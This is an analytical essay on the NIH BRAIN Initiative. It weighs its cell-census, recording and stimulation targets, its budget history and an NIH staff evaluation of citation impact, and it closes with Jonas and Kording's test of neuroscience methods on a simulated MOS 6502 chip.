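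The 2019 reviewers listed this target as unmet. The Allen Institute for Brain Science had bred the largest set of Cre lines for the visual cortex, but each line typically labelled several of the cell types found by sequencing. The reviewers also noted a shortage of antibodies that recognise particular types.

NIH then set up a programme called the Armamentarium for Precision Brain Cell Access, which uses the atlases to design the tools. Some of the atlas data show which stretches of DNA are active in each type of cell, including enhancers, short sequences that help to turn on nearby genes. Researchers copy an enhancer that is active in one cell type, attach it to the gene they want to deliver, and package both in a harmless virus. The virus enters many kinds of cell, but the gene turns on mainly in those where the enhancer is active. According to Ngai, the programme is also engineering viruses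 that cross from the bloodstream into the brain and avoid other organs, so researchers would not have to inject the brain directly.

These viruses don't require breeding animals, so researchers can use them in rats, monkeys and samples of human tissue. The programme's teams published a large collection of them in 2025. Many of those for the cortex target subclasses, which are several levels above the finest divisions of the tree, and one subclass can contain many of the mouse brain's 5,000 clusters. So how close the programme came to 200 types depends on which level counts as a type.

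### Recording with silicon probes

*Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) described the state of the art when the programme began. Electrode arrays could record about 250 neurons, and microscopes could film hundreds to thousands in behaving mice, with a time resolution of about a tenth of a second.

Electrode recordings were hard to scale up partly because every contact needed its own wire out of the brain. A probe that amplifies and digitises the signals itself can send many of them down a few shared wires. NIH's planners asked for silicon probes of this kind within five years, with hundreds to thousands of contacts arranged in three dimensions.

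The Neuropixels probe, published in 2017, met most of that description. Its shank is 70 micrometres wide and 20 thick, so it displaces little tissue, and contacts run along its length through several brain regions. The probe records from a few hundred contacts at a time, and the experimenter can switch among the rest. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) describes an experiment in which two probes of a later version covered more than 6,000 sites in one mouse. The researchers reached most of those sites by switching, rather than recording from all of them at once. The contacts also lie along narrow shanks, and in 2019 NIH's reviewers still wanted probes with other layouts.

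Each contact picks up spikes from several nearby neurons, and each neuron's spikes appear on several contacts, more weakly on those farther away. In a step called spike sorting, software groups spikes with a similar shape and a similar pattern across contacts to work out which came from the same neuron. A neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike, so one check is whether a supposed single neuron often appears to do so. If it does, the software has probably merged spikes from two neurons.

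The number of neurons that a probe records is thus an estimate. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, noted that the field had no consensus on how to sort spikes. Sorting also favours cells with large or frequent spikes. Fairhall (2021), in *In Silico*, put the yield of Neuropixels at around a thousand neurons. Larger totals combine many recordings. One project that Urai and colleagues cite measured about 30,000 neurons, but over many sessions, so its data cannot show how all of them behaved at the same moment.

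### Recording with light

The plan set its largest numerical targets for optical instruments. They were to record the activity of 10,000 to 100,000 neurons by 2020, with equipment that ordinary laboratories could use, and of 1 to 10 million by 2025.

Most large recordings in mammals use two-photon microscopes, which film the glow of calcium indicators. An indicator molecule lights up only if it absorbs two photons almost simultaneously, which rarely happens outside the laser's focus. The microscope can therefore assign the light to that point even though the tissue scatters it on the way out. But it has to sweep the focus through the tissue, so recording more neurons normally means measuring each one less often.

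Researchers have improved several parts of this system. According to the 2019 reviewers, the best calcium indicators had ten times the signal-to-noise ratio of those from a decade earlier and could sometimes reveal single spikes. New microscopes covered a wider area or reached deeper into the brain. Hundreds of laboratories were using the miniscope, an open-source microscope small enough for a mouse to carry on its head. The miniscope clearly succeeded by the plan's own test, which was whether a tool spreads beyond its makers.

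In 2019 the reviewers judged that the higher target was still out of reach. Two years later, Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory reported million-neuron recordings made with light beads microscopy. This method splits each laser pulse into a column of spots that arrive at different depths one after another, so a single sweep covers a whole volume.

That result reached the bottom of the target range four years early, but the microscope returned to each neuron only about twice a second, far too slowly to time individual spikes. NIH's planners had anticipated the trade-off between neuron count and speed, and proposed comparing counts at the same time resolution. By that standard the million is less impressive, since some of the smaller recordings from 2013 were several times faster. The million-neuron recording was also one laboratory's record, well above normal practice. *Synthetic Data Resource and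 Benchmarks for Time Cell Analysis and Detection Algorithms* reviews earlier recordings and gives about 10,000 cells as the upper end for fast volume imaging.

Fairhall cites a second paper, published in 2016, for the figure of a million. Its title refers to "optical access" to an estimated million neurons, meaning that a microscope could reach that many, which is easier than recording them all at once.

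The planners also wanted sensors for the chemicals that neurons release. In 2014 researchers had only recently made a genetic sensor for glutamate, the main chemical that excites neurons, and had no good ones for dopamine, serotonin and several others. Most of the newer sensors consist of two joined proteins, one that binds the chemical and one that fluoresces. When the chemical attaches, the first protein changes shape and the second becomes brighter. By 2019 such sensors covered a range of chemicals, including dopamine. An audit could easily overlook them because they don't increase the number of neurons recorded, but they show chemical signalling that electrodes miss.

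### Comparing the results with the earlier trend

The number of neurons that researchers could record was rising long before 2013, so some growth would probably have happened without the programme. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording worked out the doubling time of 7.4 years, give or take 0.4, in 2011 from 56 studies going back to the 1950s. Over t years, that rate multiplies the number by

growth = 2^(t / 7.4)

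Over the 14 years from 2011 to 2025, this gives growth by a factor of 2^1.89, or about 3.7. Starting from 250 neurons, the forecast is about 930. Stevenson and Kording expected physiologists to reach around 1,000 within about 15 years, according to Musacchio.

Later estimates show faster growth, although the Stevenson Lab's running list, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives a doubling time of about seven years. Urai and colleagues added newer recordings and concluded that electrodes had kept up with the 2011 forecast and that imaging had exceeded it. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) used their data to fit separate curves for the two methods. The last column of the table shows what each rate would produce over 14 years.

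| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, Stevenson and Kording (2011) | 7.4 years | 3.7-fold |
| Electrodes, Stevenson's update | 6 years | 5-fold |
| Electrodes, Stevenson's reanalysis in 2021 | 4.5 to 5.6 years | 6- to 9-fold |
| Electrodes, xcorr's accelerating curve | 3.6 years | 15-fold |
| Imaging, xcorr | Just under 2 years | About 130-fold |

The electrode estimates differ mainly because they use different statistical methods. The usual method weights every study equally, while xcorr's gives more weight to the largest recordings, which are mostly recent. Growth from about 250 neurons in 2013 to about 1,000 in 2021 is two doublings in eight years, or one every four years. This supports a moderate acceleration, though both counts are approximate. If a probe still yields about a thousand neurons today, that is close to what the 2011 trend predicted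 for the mid-2020s.

NIH's targets required growth much faster than any of these rates. The number of neurons imaged would have had to rise from about 1,000 in 2013 to a million in 2025, doubling about every 14 months. Vaziri's laboratory reached a million before 2025 by accepting slower sampling.

Urai and colleagues estimated that it might take two decades to a century before every neuron in a mouse's brain can be recorded. If the number of neurons recorded by imaging started at 10,000 and doubled every two years, it would reach the mouse's 100 million in about 27 years. Electrodes, starting from 1,000 neurons and doubling every 7.4 years, would take more than 120 years.

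### Controlling chosen cells

The programme's results on controlling neural activity are the hardest to assess. In 2013 optogenetics could switch a whole class of cells on or off near the tip of an optical fibre. NIH's planners wanted independent control of 100 cells in year six (2021), with the number rising tenfold each year, and mentioned a million as an ambitious goal.

The main technique for this is holographic stimulation. Researchers give the neurons a light-sensitive channel and film them to see which ones are active. A device then shapes a laser beam into many small spots, each aimed at one chosen neuron, while the researchers film the response using a second laser. In 2019 laboratories led by Yuste and Karl Deisseroth each used the method to trigger a trained response in mice by stimulating a few dozen neurons or fewer in the visual cortex. This came close to the plan's early milestone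 of replaying recorded activity into the same circuit.

A few dozen neurons is still short of the first of the planners' successive targets. Each additional cell needs its own light, and too much light heats the tissue. The planners had warned in 2014 that laser power would quickly become a limit.

The official accounts don't show how much progress researchers have made since. In the summary of their findings, the 2019 reviewers wrote that all the major goals for intervention were "in the process of being completed", but gave no number of cells. Year six had not yet begun, so they could not have checked the later milestones. Ngai's review of the first decade gives no number either. It emphasises brain-stimulation treatments, which require far less precision.

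### Who paid for the tools

The programme deserves much of the credit for the cell atlases. NIH planned the census, paid for the pilots, and coordinated more than 250 researchers working to common standards. But the field is older than the programme. The Allen Institute had been mapping gene activity in the mouse brain since 2003, and in 2012 it began its own classification of cells in the visual cortex. Sequencing was also becoming cheaper for reasons unrelated to neuroscience. Some atlas of the mouse brain would probably exist by now without the programme, but nobody can say how much later it would have come or how complete it would be.

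Neuropixels is the clearest case of a tool that the programme did not pay for. The first probe came from a collaboration funded mainly by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Allen Institute, and two British charities, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and Wellcome. NIH's 2019 reviewers said plainly that the money came from outside the initiative, but later summaries can suggest otherwise. Ngai wrote that the programme had supported "the development and application" of new tools and listed high-density electrodes among them, though NIH could have supported only the application of the first Neuropixels probe.

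The initiative's boundary is unclear because the Allen Institute and the Hughes institute's Janelia campus were partners from its launch. The probe can reasonably count as a product of the BRAIN Initiative if the name means the whole alliance, but not as something NIH's money bought.

Urai and colleagues wrote that Neuropixels had considerably accelerated growth in the number of cells recorded. If so, the best evidence that electrode recordings outpaced the old trend largely shows what private funding achieved.

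Credit for progress in imaging is shared more widely. Fairhall wrote that BRAIN money had helped to scale up calcium imaging. xcorr attributed much of the speed of progress to the markets for phone cameras and telecommunications, which had made good light sensors very cheap. Neuroscientists already had calcium indicators, optogenetics and chemogenetics when the programme began, and NIH then paid for many improvements to these methods.

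People close to the programme also disagree about which kind of grant worked. Ngai called the cell census a triumph of team science. Fairhall, writing two years before the whole-brain atlas, thought the programme's main successes had come from funding many separate laboratories, which spread the risk and kept ideas competing. Both may be right, since the census had a definite product and a large team could divide the work, while the best design for a new sensor or microscope was much harder to know in advance.

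### Why counting outputs cannot show understanding

Fairhall described large data sets as a safe choice for funders because progress on them can be counted in neurons or cubic millimetres, whereas progress on a scientific question is much harder to quantify. The Allen Institute's project on the mouse visual cortex, for example, produced what Fairhall called the most complete description so far of the cell types in the cortex and thalamus, along with a large public database of responses to images. Hundreds of papers followed, but it was still unclear how the cells and their activity give rise to perception.

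Large recordings can leave even simple descriptive questions open, such as what share of neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex respond to images. In the project with 30,000 neurons across the brain, about 18% of those in this area responded to striped patterns. Another Neuropixels project showed mice a wider variety of images and identified the part of the scene that drove a cell for up to 70% of neurons. A third project used calcium imaging on about 60,000 neurons and found many that did not respond to any of the images. Urai and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the recording method, because spike sorting tends to miss quiet cells. The choice of images also matters, so recording more neurons without changing the experiment would not resolve the disagreement.

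Stevenson and Kording examined what larger recordings add by predicting when a neuron would fire. When their model used only external variables, such as movement direction, recording more neurons did not improve the prediction for each neuron. When the model also used the activity of the other recorded neurons, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of their number. Going from 250 neurons to 1,000 would improve the prediction about as much as going from 1,000 to 4,000. They expected the gains to level off once a recording included most of a neuron's relevant inputs. Even a model that predicts firing well may not explain what the circuit does.

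*Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (Kording, 2011) predicted that better molecular tools would eventually move the bottleneck in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it. Researchers can already record nearly the whole brain of a worm or a larval zebrafish, which offers a way to measure how much each additional neuron contributes. Urai and colleagues suggested analysing larger and larger samples of the neurons in these recordings to see what a partial recording misses. In 2019 NIH's reviewers expected such recordings to lead soon to an estimate of how many neurons are needed to account for an animal's behaviour.

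## What the spending and citation data show

Besides the counts of neurons and cell types, the programme's funding from Congress and other scientists' citations of the papers it paid for bear on what it achieved. The citation figures come mainly from one evaluation by NIH's own staff, and they support a narrower conclusion than the staff drew.

### The budget against the plan

Congress gave the programme $500 million in fiscal 2020 and $560 million in fiscal 2021, according to a message from Ngai to researchers. The programme's planners had recommended $400 million and $500 million for those years. The budget peaked at $680 million in 2023, then fell by about 40% in a single year.

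Congress put base funding in the budgets of the ten NIH institutes that run the programme and added a supplement under the 21st Century Cures Act. This 2016 law fixed yearly amounts in advance for several NIH projects and ran until fiscal 2026. The table draws on *U.S. BRAIN Initiative set to lose $81 million this year* (Voyles Askham, 2025) and on later reports from The Transmitter, the neuroscience news site that published it. The split for 2023 assumes that base funding was the same as in 2024.

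| Fiscal year | Recommended | Received | From the Cures Act | From base funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $500M | $680M | about $450M | about $230M |
| 2024 | $500M | $402M | $172M | $230M |
| 2025 | $500M | $321M | $91M | $230M |
| 2026 | – | $429M | $195M | $234M |
| 2027 | – | undecided | $0 | undecided |

Most of the swings in funding follow the schedule in the 2016 Cures Act, so they are poor evidence of what Congress thought of the results. In 2025, for example, Congress cut the supplement to the level set in the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It could have made up the difference with base funding. The Senate asked for enough to return the programme to its 2023 budget, but the final law did not include this.

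Base funding shrank before the Cures Act supplement did. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* put NIH's own contribution in 2022 at $468 million, about twice the later figure. The NIH BRAIN Initiative blamed the 2024 shortfall partly on a 2023 drop in the BRAIN money that Congress gave the neurology and mental health institutes. An unusually large Cures Act payment hid that drop in 2023, and Congress did not restore the base funding when the payment shrank.

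Cory Miller, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Diego, estimated in March 2025 that the programme would lose roughly $1 billion by 2026. That is about right if losses are measured from the 2023 peak, since the gap over the next three years comes to $888 million. The shortfall against the plan is much smaller. The budgets for 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025 add up to $1.96 billion, compared with the $2 billion recommended for those years, and the programme received at least $468 million in 2022. Before inflation, the second phase got close to the total its planners wanted. But they had assumed a level budget, and the actual budget fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025, during the years set aside for using the new tools to answer questions.

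### What the cuts closed, and the 2027 budget

After the 2024 cut, NIH stopped accepting new applications for the Targeted BRAIN Circuits Projects. These grants paid single laboratories and small groups to study how particular neural circuits work, which was the purpose of the plan's second phase. Grants for early-stage recording technology and for theories stayed open, and the Zuckerman Institute, a neuroscience centre at Columbia University, listed 2026 deadlines for both. Miller thought the programme had made amazing progress on targeting specific cell types and circuits, but that the step of finding out how those parts function within the human brain had been shelved.

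The 2026 increase may fund less research than it appears to. NIH has begun paying for more of its grants several years in advance, which leaves less money each year for new ones. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026) reports that this contributed to a 37% fall in the number of neuroscience grants awarded in 2025. Congress let the practice continue at the same level in 2026.

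In fiscal 2027 the programme loses its $195 million from the Cures Act. In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million in base funding to replace it. The House Appropriations Committee approved a bill in June 2026 with no direct Cures Act money, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on 16 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year, and no final law appears to have been enacted by early December. If Congress keeps base funding at its 2026 level, the programme will have about $234 million, a third of its peak.

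### An evaluation by the programme's own staff

The main quantitative study of the initiative's results is *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience*, by Bader, Bingham and colleagues (*eLife*, 2025). They work at NIH, and several of them help run the grants they assessed. They examined about $1 billion of awards for research on neural circuits between 2014 and 2023. Each project had to study both behaviour and neural activity, and use quantitative methods.

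NIH had separated this research from technology development in 2015, so the evaluation leaves out the cell census and the grants for new probes and microscopes. It mostly covers scientists who used tools to study circuits. This omission is a large gap for a funder who wants to know whether building instruments is worthwhile, although the evaluated grants are the ones in which the new instruments should have started to produce answers.

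Team projects received $403 million and small-laboratory projects $384 million, the near-even split that BRAIN 2025 had called for. The paper also gives the small-laboratory figure as $348 million, which matches the sum of its parts. Another $100 million went to studies of people in whom researchers could record or stimulate directly inside the brain.

The remaining $65 million, or 7% of the circuit grant money, paid for theories, models and methods. The whole programme received $1.74 billion in 2020, 2021 and 2023 alone, so the $65 million was less than 4% of its funding. The planned budget for the cell census was almost four times that amount.

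Both percentages leave out some of NIH's spending on theory. The other circuit grants also had to include quantitative methods, and NIH and the National Science Foundation fund computational neuroscience through a separate joint programme. But some of the $65 million went to software that few people would call theory, such as code for processing calcium imaging, which was among the most popular products.

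NIH treated theory as another kind of tool to build. The grants lasted three years, and applicants had to arrange for the intended users to evaluate what they made. They could run experiments only to estimate a model's parameters or to check that the product worked. After the first round, NIH also required results at the level of single cells and fractions of a second. These rules make sense for software that other laboratories will adopt, but they would probably have excluded even a good theory about how whole brain regions divide up a task.

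### How the papers compare with those from ordinary grants

Bader and colleagues counted the papers from each grant and the citations to them. Raw citation counts are hard to compare because older papers have had longer to collect them and some topics have more researchers than others. The Relative Citation Ratio (RCR) adjusts for both:

RCR = a paper's citation rate / the typical citation rate for papers on the same topic from the same year

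A paper's relative citation ratio (RCR) compares its yearly citations with those of papers on the same topic. The topic is defined by the paper's co-citation network, meaning the other papers that authors cite alongside it. If a paper gets 12 citations a year and similar papers typically get six, its RCR is 2. A value of 1.0 is typical.

The comparison group is 127 ordinary NIH research grants, known as parent R01s, which produced 2,095 articles. Scientists propose their own topics for these grants, which usually last five years. The table gives medians. Its last column is a recalculation, explained below, for the four grant types whose total cost and number of grants the paper lists.

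| Type of grant | Papers per grant | Citations per grant | RCR per paper | Citations per $1M, as published | Citations per $1M, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory, pilot | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Small laboratory, full | 4 | 48 | 1.7 | 14 | 21 |
| Team, pilot | 9 | 132 | 1.5 | 38 | 44 |
| Team, full | 25 | 669 | 2.6 | 195 | 52 |
| Human studies, pilot | 11 | 212 | 2.5 | 62 | – |
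| Human studies, full | 6 | 73 | 1.9 | 21 | – |
| Theories, models and methods | 9 | 79 | 1.2 | 23 | – |
| Ordinary NIH grant | 9 | 191 | 1.1 | 117 | – |

Every type of BRAIN grant has a higher median RCR than ordinary grants. The full team grants rank highest on papers, citations and RCR. On raw counts of papers and citations, both types of small-laboratory grant and the full human grants rank below ordinary grants, while the human pilots rank slightly above them. Bader and colleagues described the publication rates of the full small-laboratory and human grants as similar to those of ordinary grants. That description is too favorable to the full small-laboratory grants, which produced a median of four papers, compared with nine for ordinary grants.

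The published figures for citations per million dollars appear to be wrong. A full team grant cost $12.8 million on average and received 669 citations, which is about 52 per million dollars, but the published figure is 195. For all seven types of BRAIN grant, the published figure equals the number of citations divided by about $3.43 million, even though a small-laboratory pilot cost only $0.6 million. It seems that someone applied a single average cost to every type. The paper's figures for publications per million dollars don't have this problem.

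The recalculated column divides the median citations by the average cost of each type of grant. This measure is rough, because it mixes a median with an average and some grants were still running, but it reverses the ranking. Ordinary grants produced more than twice as many citations per dollar as the team grants and over five times as many as the full small-laboratory grants. Citations therefore give little support to the paper's conclusion that the programme was "fiscally efficient".

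The theory grants look better after the same correction. They produced nine papers each, at seven papers per million dollars, so a typical one must have cost about $1.3 million. Its 79 citations come to around 60 per million dollars, slightly more than for the team grants. The theory grants also produced more papers per dollar than any other type, including the ordinary grants.

### The comparison group that reviewers asked for

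The first version of the study, which *eLife* published in April 2025, did not include the ordinary grants. Bader and colleagues showed only that the median RCR for each type of grant was between 1.2 and 2.6, and concluded that all the grants had an impressive impact.

One reviewer of *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*, as that version was called, pointed out that grant applications face tough competition, so the projects that win are likely to have more impact than the average work in their field. A high RCR might therefore reflect NIH's usual selection of good proposals rather than any effect of the BRAIN Initiative. The reviewer guessed that this was not the explanation but wanted a comparison group of other funded projects to check. The editors agreed and rated the evidence for impact incomplete.

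The added group partly answers the objection. Ordinary grants also had to win a competition, and their median RCR was 1.1, so grant review alone would not explain the team grants' 2.6. The new comparison is less favorable to the theory grants, whose 1.2 is barely above the ordinary level.

The comparison still can't show that the BRAIN Initiative caused the difference. A large new programme with dedicated funding may have attracted laboratories whose papers would have been widely cited anyway. The team grants also cost about seven times as much as ordinary ones, and papers from big collaborations may be cited more partly because more people work on them and later cite them. A stronger test would compare applicants who narrowly won a BRAIN grant with those who narrowly missed one. NIH could run this test because it keeps records of both groups.

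The two groups differ in other ways too. Bader and colleagues drew the ordinary grants from a pool that included molecular, developmental and disease research, and they don't describe matching the groups by budget or starting date. The timing probably lowers the BRAIN grants' raw citation counts. NIH introduced the five-year team grants only in 2017 and the data stop in 2023, so many projects had published little by then. The RCR adjusts for a paper's age, which makes it the fairer comparison here, but it still leaves out papers the projects had yet to publish.

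Another reviewer doubted that the RCR was a useful measure and questioned whether it showed that the projects had succeeded. In their published reply, Bader and colleagues defended it because it adjusts for year and topic. That adjustment does make it better than a raw citation count, but it doesn't establish that the projects succeeded.

The authors declared no competing interests, but they were judging their own programme, and they ended by urging NIH to keep the team grants. In support, they also cited an informal poll of NIH officials who work on those grants. Their access to internal records made the study possible, and they published the unfavourable raw counts. Still, outsiders have more reason to trust the counts than the authors' judgements about them.

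### From pilot grants to larger ones

NIH offered the circuit grants in two stages. A research group could run a two- or three-year pilot, then compete for a larger five-year grant. Reviewers judged the second application as a new one, and groups without a pilot could also apply. Bader and colleagues examined how often the pilots led to further funding.

| Type of pilot | Led to the larger BRAIN grant | Led to any later NIH grant |
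|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory | 13% | 30% |
| Team | 59% | 76% |
| Human studies | 73% | 73% |

The team figures cover only 17 pilots from 2014 and 2015, so 59% means ten pilots. The rate for small laboratories is low by NIH's standards. Its general pilot grants in neuroscience led to further funding 47% of the time, and a scheme for unusually risky projects did so 33% of the time. Bader and colleagues presented the low rate as a result of funding inexpensive, high-risk projects. That may be true, but a funder would want to know whether the few pilots that advanced produced something exceptional. The median small-laboratory pilot had one paper and two citations.

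The team rate looks better, but it is not unusual for large grants. Established neuroscience centres funded by the National Institute of Mental Health renewed their grants 73% of the time. The paper also compares the team rate with NIH's overall success rate of 21.3% in 2023, which makes the pilots look more successful than a fair comparison would. The overall rate covers all applicants in one year, whereas the pilot groups had already won once, had several years to try again, and could apply for a larger grant that NIH had created with them in mind.

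The counting method makes the rates less exact than they look. Staff searched for later grants with similar content, then read titles and abstracts to decide which ones continued the original work. They divided the number of later grants by the number of pilots. One pilot that led to two grants could therefore offset another that led to none, and a later grant that combined several pilots counted only once.

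A high rate of second grants shows that reviewers thought the work deserved more money. This is useful to a funder that wants to avoid committing $13 million to an untested team. The rate is weaker evidence about the science, since a project can earn a second grant by answering its question or by showing that the question needs a bigger study.

### Measuring tool use and answered questions

Bader and colleagues noted that a tool built with a single grant may spread through many laboratories without bringing its makers a follow-up grant or many citations. For software from the theory grants, they therefore also counted stars on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Users star projects to show that they like them or find them useful.

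Stars are easy to collect and show interest, but a person can star a program without running it, and a laboratory can use one every day without starring it. Stars also favour software with a broad audience, such as a program that cleans up calcium-imaging films for anyone with the right microscope, over a model of one circuit that may matter to twenty people. They cannot measure the use of physical tools such as microscopes and viruses. To apply BRAIN 2025's test of whether a tool has spread beyond its makers, NIH would have to count the independent groups that use each tool and look at what they found with it.

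The staff also found that the papers with the most media attention included work on loss of smell in COVID-19, on how mothers' brains respond to infant cries, and on a possible fourth membrane around the brain. Among the human studies, the public was most interested in decoding speech from brain activity. These are real results, but the ranking mainly reflects what interests journalists and readers.

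None of these measures shows whether the research answered a question. Researchers cite a paper when they use its data, borrow its method, build on its finding or argue against it, so a heavily cited paper may not have settled anything. A paper that settles a small dispute may get few citations because nobody needs to work on the problem afterwards.

The RCR is also limited as a measure of a programme this large because it compares neuroscience papers with other papers on the same topics. A typical paper would score about 1.0 whether the whole field was advancing quickly or standing still. If the new tools had improved everyone's research, including that of laboratories with ordinary grants, the RCR would not reflect most of the benefit. It would also not show whether the field had spent a decade publishing on the wrong questions.

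NIH may already hold better evidence. An advisory board visits the team on each full team grant every year to review its progress and weaknesses. The board usually includes a programme officer, a scientist from another BRAIN team and an invited outsider. Bader and colleagues called these visits one of the most valuable parts of the programme but did not publish a tally of the boards' conclusions. NIH could list the questions that the teams on the 22 full team grants set out to answer, and ask scientists outside the programme which ones they now consider settled.

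## Testing neuroscience methods on a chip that is fully understood

Researchers can't check a proposed explanation of a neural circuit against the right answer, because nobody has the right answer for the brain. In a ground-truth test, they instead apply a method to a system they already understand and see whether it recovers how that system works. In the best-known example in neuroscience, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran standard neuroscience analyses on a simulation of the processor from an early video-game console. They had complete, noise-free data, but the results still fell well short of explaining how the chip processes information.

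### From a broken radio to a working chip

Jonas and Kording took their inspiration from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagined biologists studying a radio the way they study cells. They would collect many identical radios, shoot them at close range with metal particles, and note which damaged part went with which fault. Lazebnik judged understanding by whether someone could repair a broken radio.

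*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) is a similar story about brain research. A neuropsychologist gathers a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer, picks out the few whose only fault is in the display, and finds that the video card is damaged in all of them. She now knows that the display needs the video card, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

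Jonas and Kording turned the thought experiment into a real one using the MOS 6502, a chip that went on sale in 1975 and ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wires, much as researchers trace neurons for a connectome. The group's wiring diagram has 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, plus 1,018 simpler ones that the group inferred. A simulator based on the diagram gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, and is accurate enough to run games.

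Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They recorded the games starting up rather than being played, because the simulator was too slow and the joystick hardware had not been reconstructed.

Engineers can describe this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. An arithmetic unit then works on numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the analyses would lead towards this description.

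### The wiring diagram and the "Donkey Kong transistor"

The first analysis used only the chip's wiring. Jonas and Kording had written an algorithm for connectomes that sorts cells into types by which cells they connect to and how far away those cells are. They ran it on the part of the chip that holds three of the registers. It identified the transistors that store a value between ticks of the chip's clock, two groups that mostly turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, and a group that controls when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip.

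They had first published this result in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), where they counted it as a success because the types were "recognizable to computer architects". In 2017 they called it superficially impressive. They pointed out that all 3,510 transistors are physically the same, and that sorting them into types comes nowhere near explaining how the processor works. Both readings are reasonable. The algorithm recovered real roles from the wiring, but identifying them took the original schematics, and a list of roles doesn't give the sequence of steps that adds two numbers. The BRAIN Initiative's census of cell types similarly lists the brain's parts without explaining how they carry out a computation.

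The second analysis copied lesion studies, in which researchers damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 stopped only one. Disabling any one of the other 1,565 or so made no difference.

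The chip has no parts reserved for a game, so it would be careless to conclude that the 186 include some "Donkey Kong transistors". Its transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, but an invented example shows how one of them could still look specialised. Suppose a faulty transistor in an adder loses the carry from the lowest binary digit. That carry is needed only when both numbers are odd, so the sum of two odd numbers comes out two too low (3 + 1 gives 2), while all other sums are correct. If Donkey Kong is the only game that adds two odd numbers while starting up, perhaps to find the next instruction, it will be the only game that crashes, even though the transistor's job is just to carry a digit.

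The 200 transistors that stopped two games show the same thing in real data. If Jonas and Kording had left out Pitfall, they would have counted a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong and Pitfall as specific to Donkey Kong. The label depends on which other games the experimenter happened to try, and a fourth game would probably have removed some of the 186 from the list.

Jonas and Kording described their "lesions" as removing transistors, but according to their methods section, they forced each one permanently on. This is more like making a neuron fire constantly than killing it, and actually removing the transistors might have produced different counts.

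### Five analyses of the chip's activity

For the other five analyses, Jonas and Kording only recorded the chip's activity. They treated each switch from off to on as a spike, so every transistor had a spike train like a neuron's.

A tuning curve shows how a neuron's firing rate changes with some feature of what the animal sees or does. Neuroscientists have used these curves for decades to infer what a neuron is for. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's spike rate during Space Invaders against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting it. They probably appear tuned because different stages of the game use different parts of the chip and also happen to differ in brightness.

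They next looked for transistors that switched together in a random sample of 64. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but the sample as a whole switched in strongly coordinated patterns that independent transistors would not produce. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in neurons and often hope it will reveal how the cells interact, but in the chip it results from very simple interactions.

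Neuroscientists also study the average activity of a region, using functional MRI or an electrode that picks up the combined signal of many cells. Jonas and Kording averaged the switching within five regions of the chip. Each region had its own rhythms, and their strength fell with frequency roughly as it does in brains. Some researchers think that pattern is a sign that the brain keeps itself near a tipping point between order and disorder. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about how information flows.

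The sixth analysis used Granger causality, a statistic for estimating which regions influence which. It compares two predictions of a signal Y, one made from Y's own past and one that also uses the past of another signal, X. The usual score is

G = ln(error variance using Y's past / error variance using the past of both X and Y)

If X's past doesn't help predict Y, G is about zero. If it does, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y, though X may predict Y without causing it. Jonas and Kording used a version that also accounts for the other regions. It correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it wrongly linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

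Someone without the chip's design could not have told the right links from the wrong ones. In a public question session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), Kording said that neuroscience has a social problem with such measures. The statisticians who compute them know that they don't show causes, he said, but every experimentalist he had discussed them with wanted to read them as if they did.

The last analysis was the only one to use the activity of every transistor at once. Dimension reduction, which Gao and Ganguli's theory also relies on, summarises many signals with a few. Jonas and Kording used a form of it called non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activity X as

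X ≈ W × H

W holds a small number of patterns across the transistors, H holds the strength of each pattern over time, and neither contains negative numbers. They chose six patterns because that number was the easiest to interpret, then compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns matched opposite phases of the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

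These are real features of the design, recovered without any knowledge of it. Jonas and Kording thought they gave only minor insight into how the chip processes information. They could name the patterns only because they had the 25 signals to compare them with, and neuroscientists have no such list for the brain.

### Whether a chip is a fair stand-in for a brain

When Jonas presented the work at a Kavli Foundation workshop in 2015, some neuroscientists said they had thought of the same experiment ten years earlier and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016).

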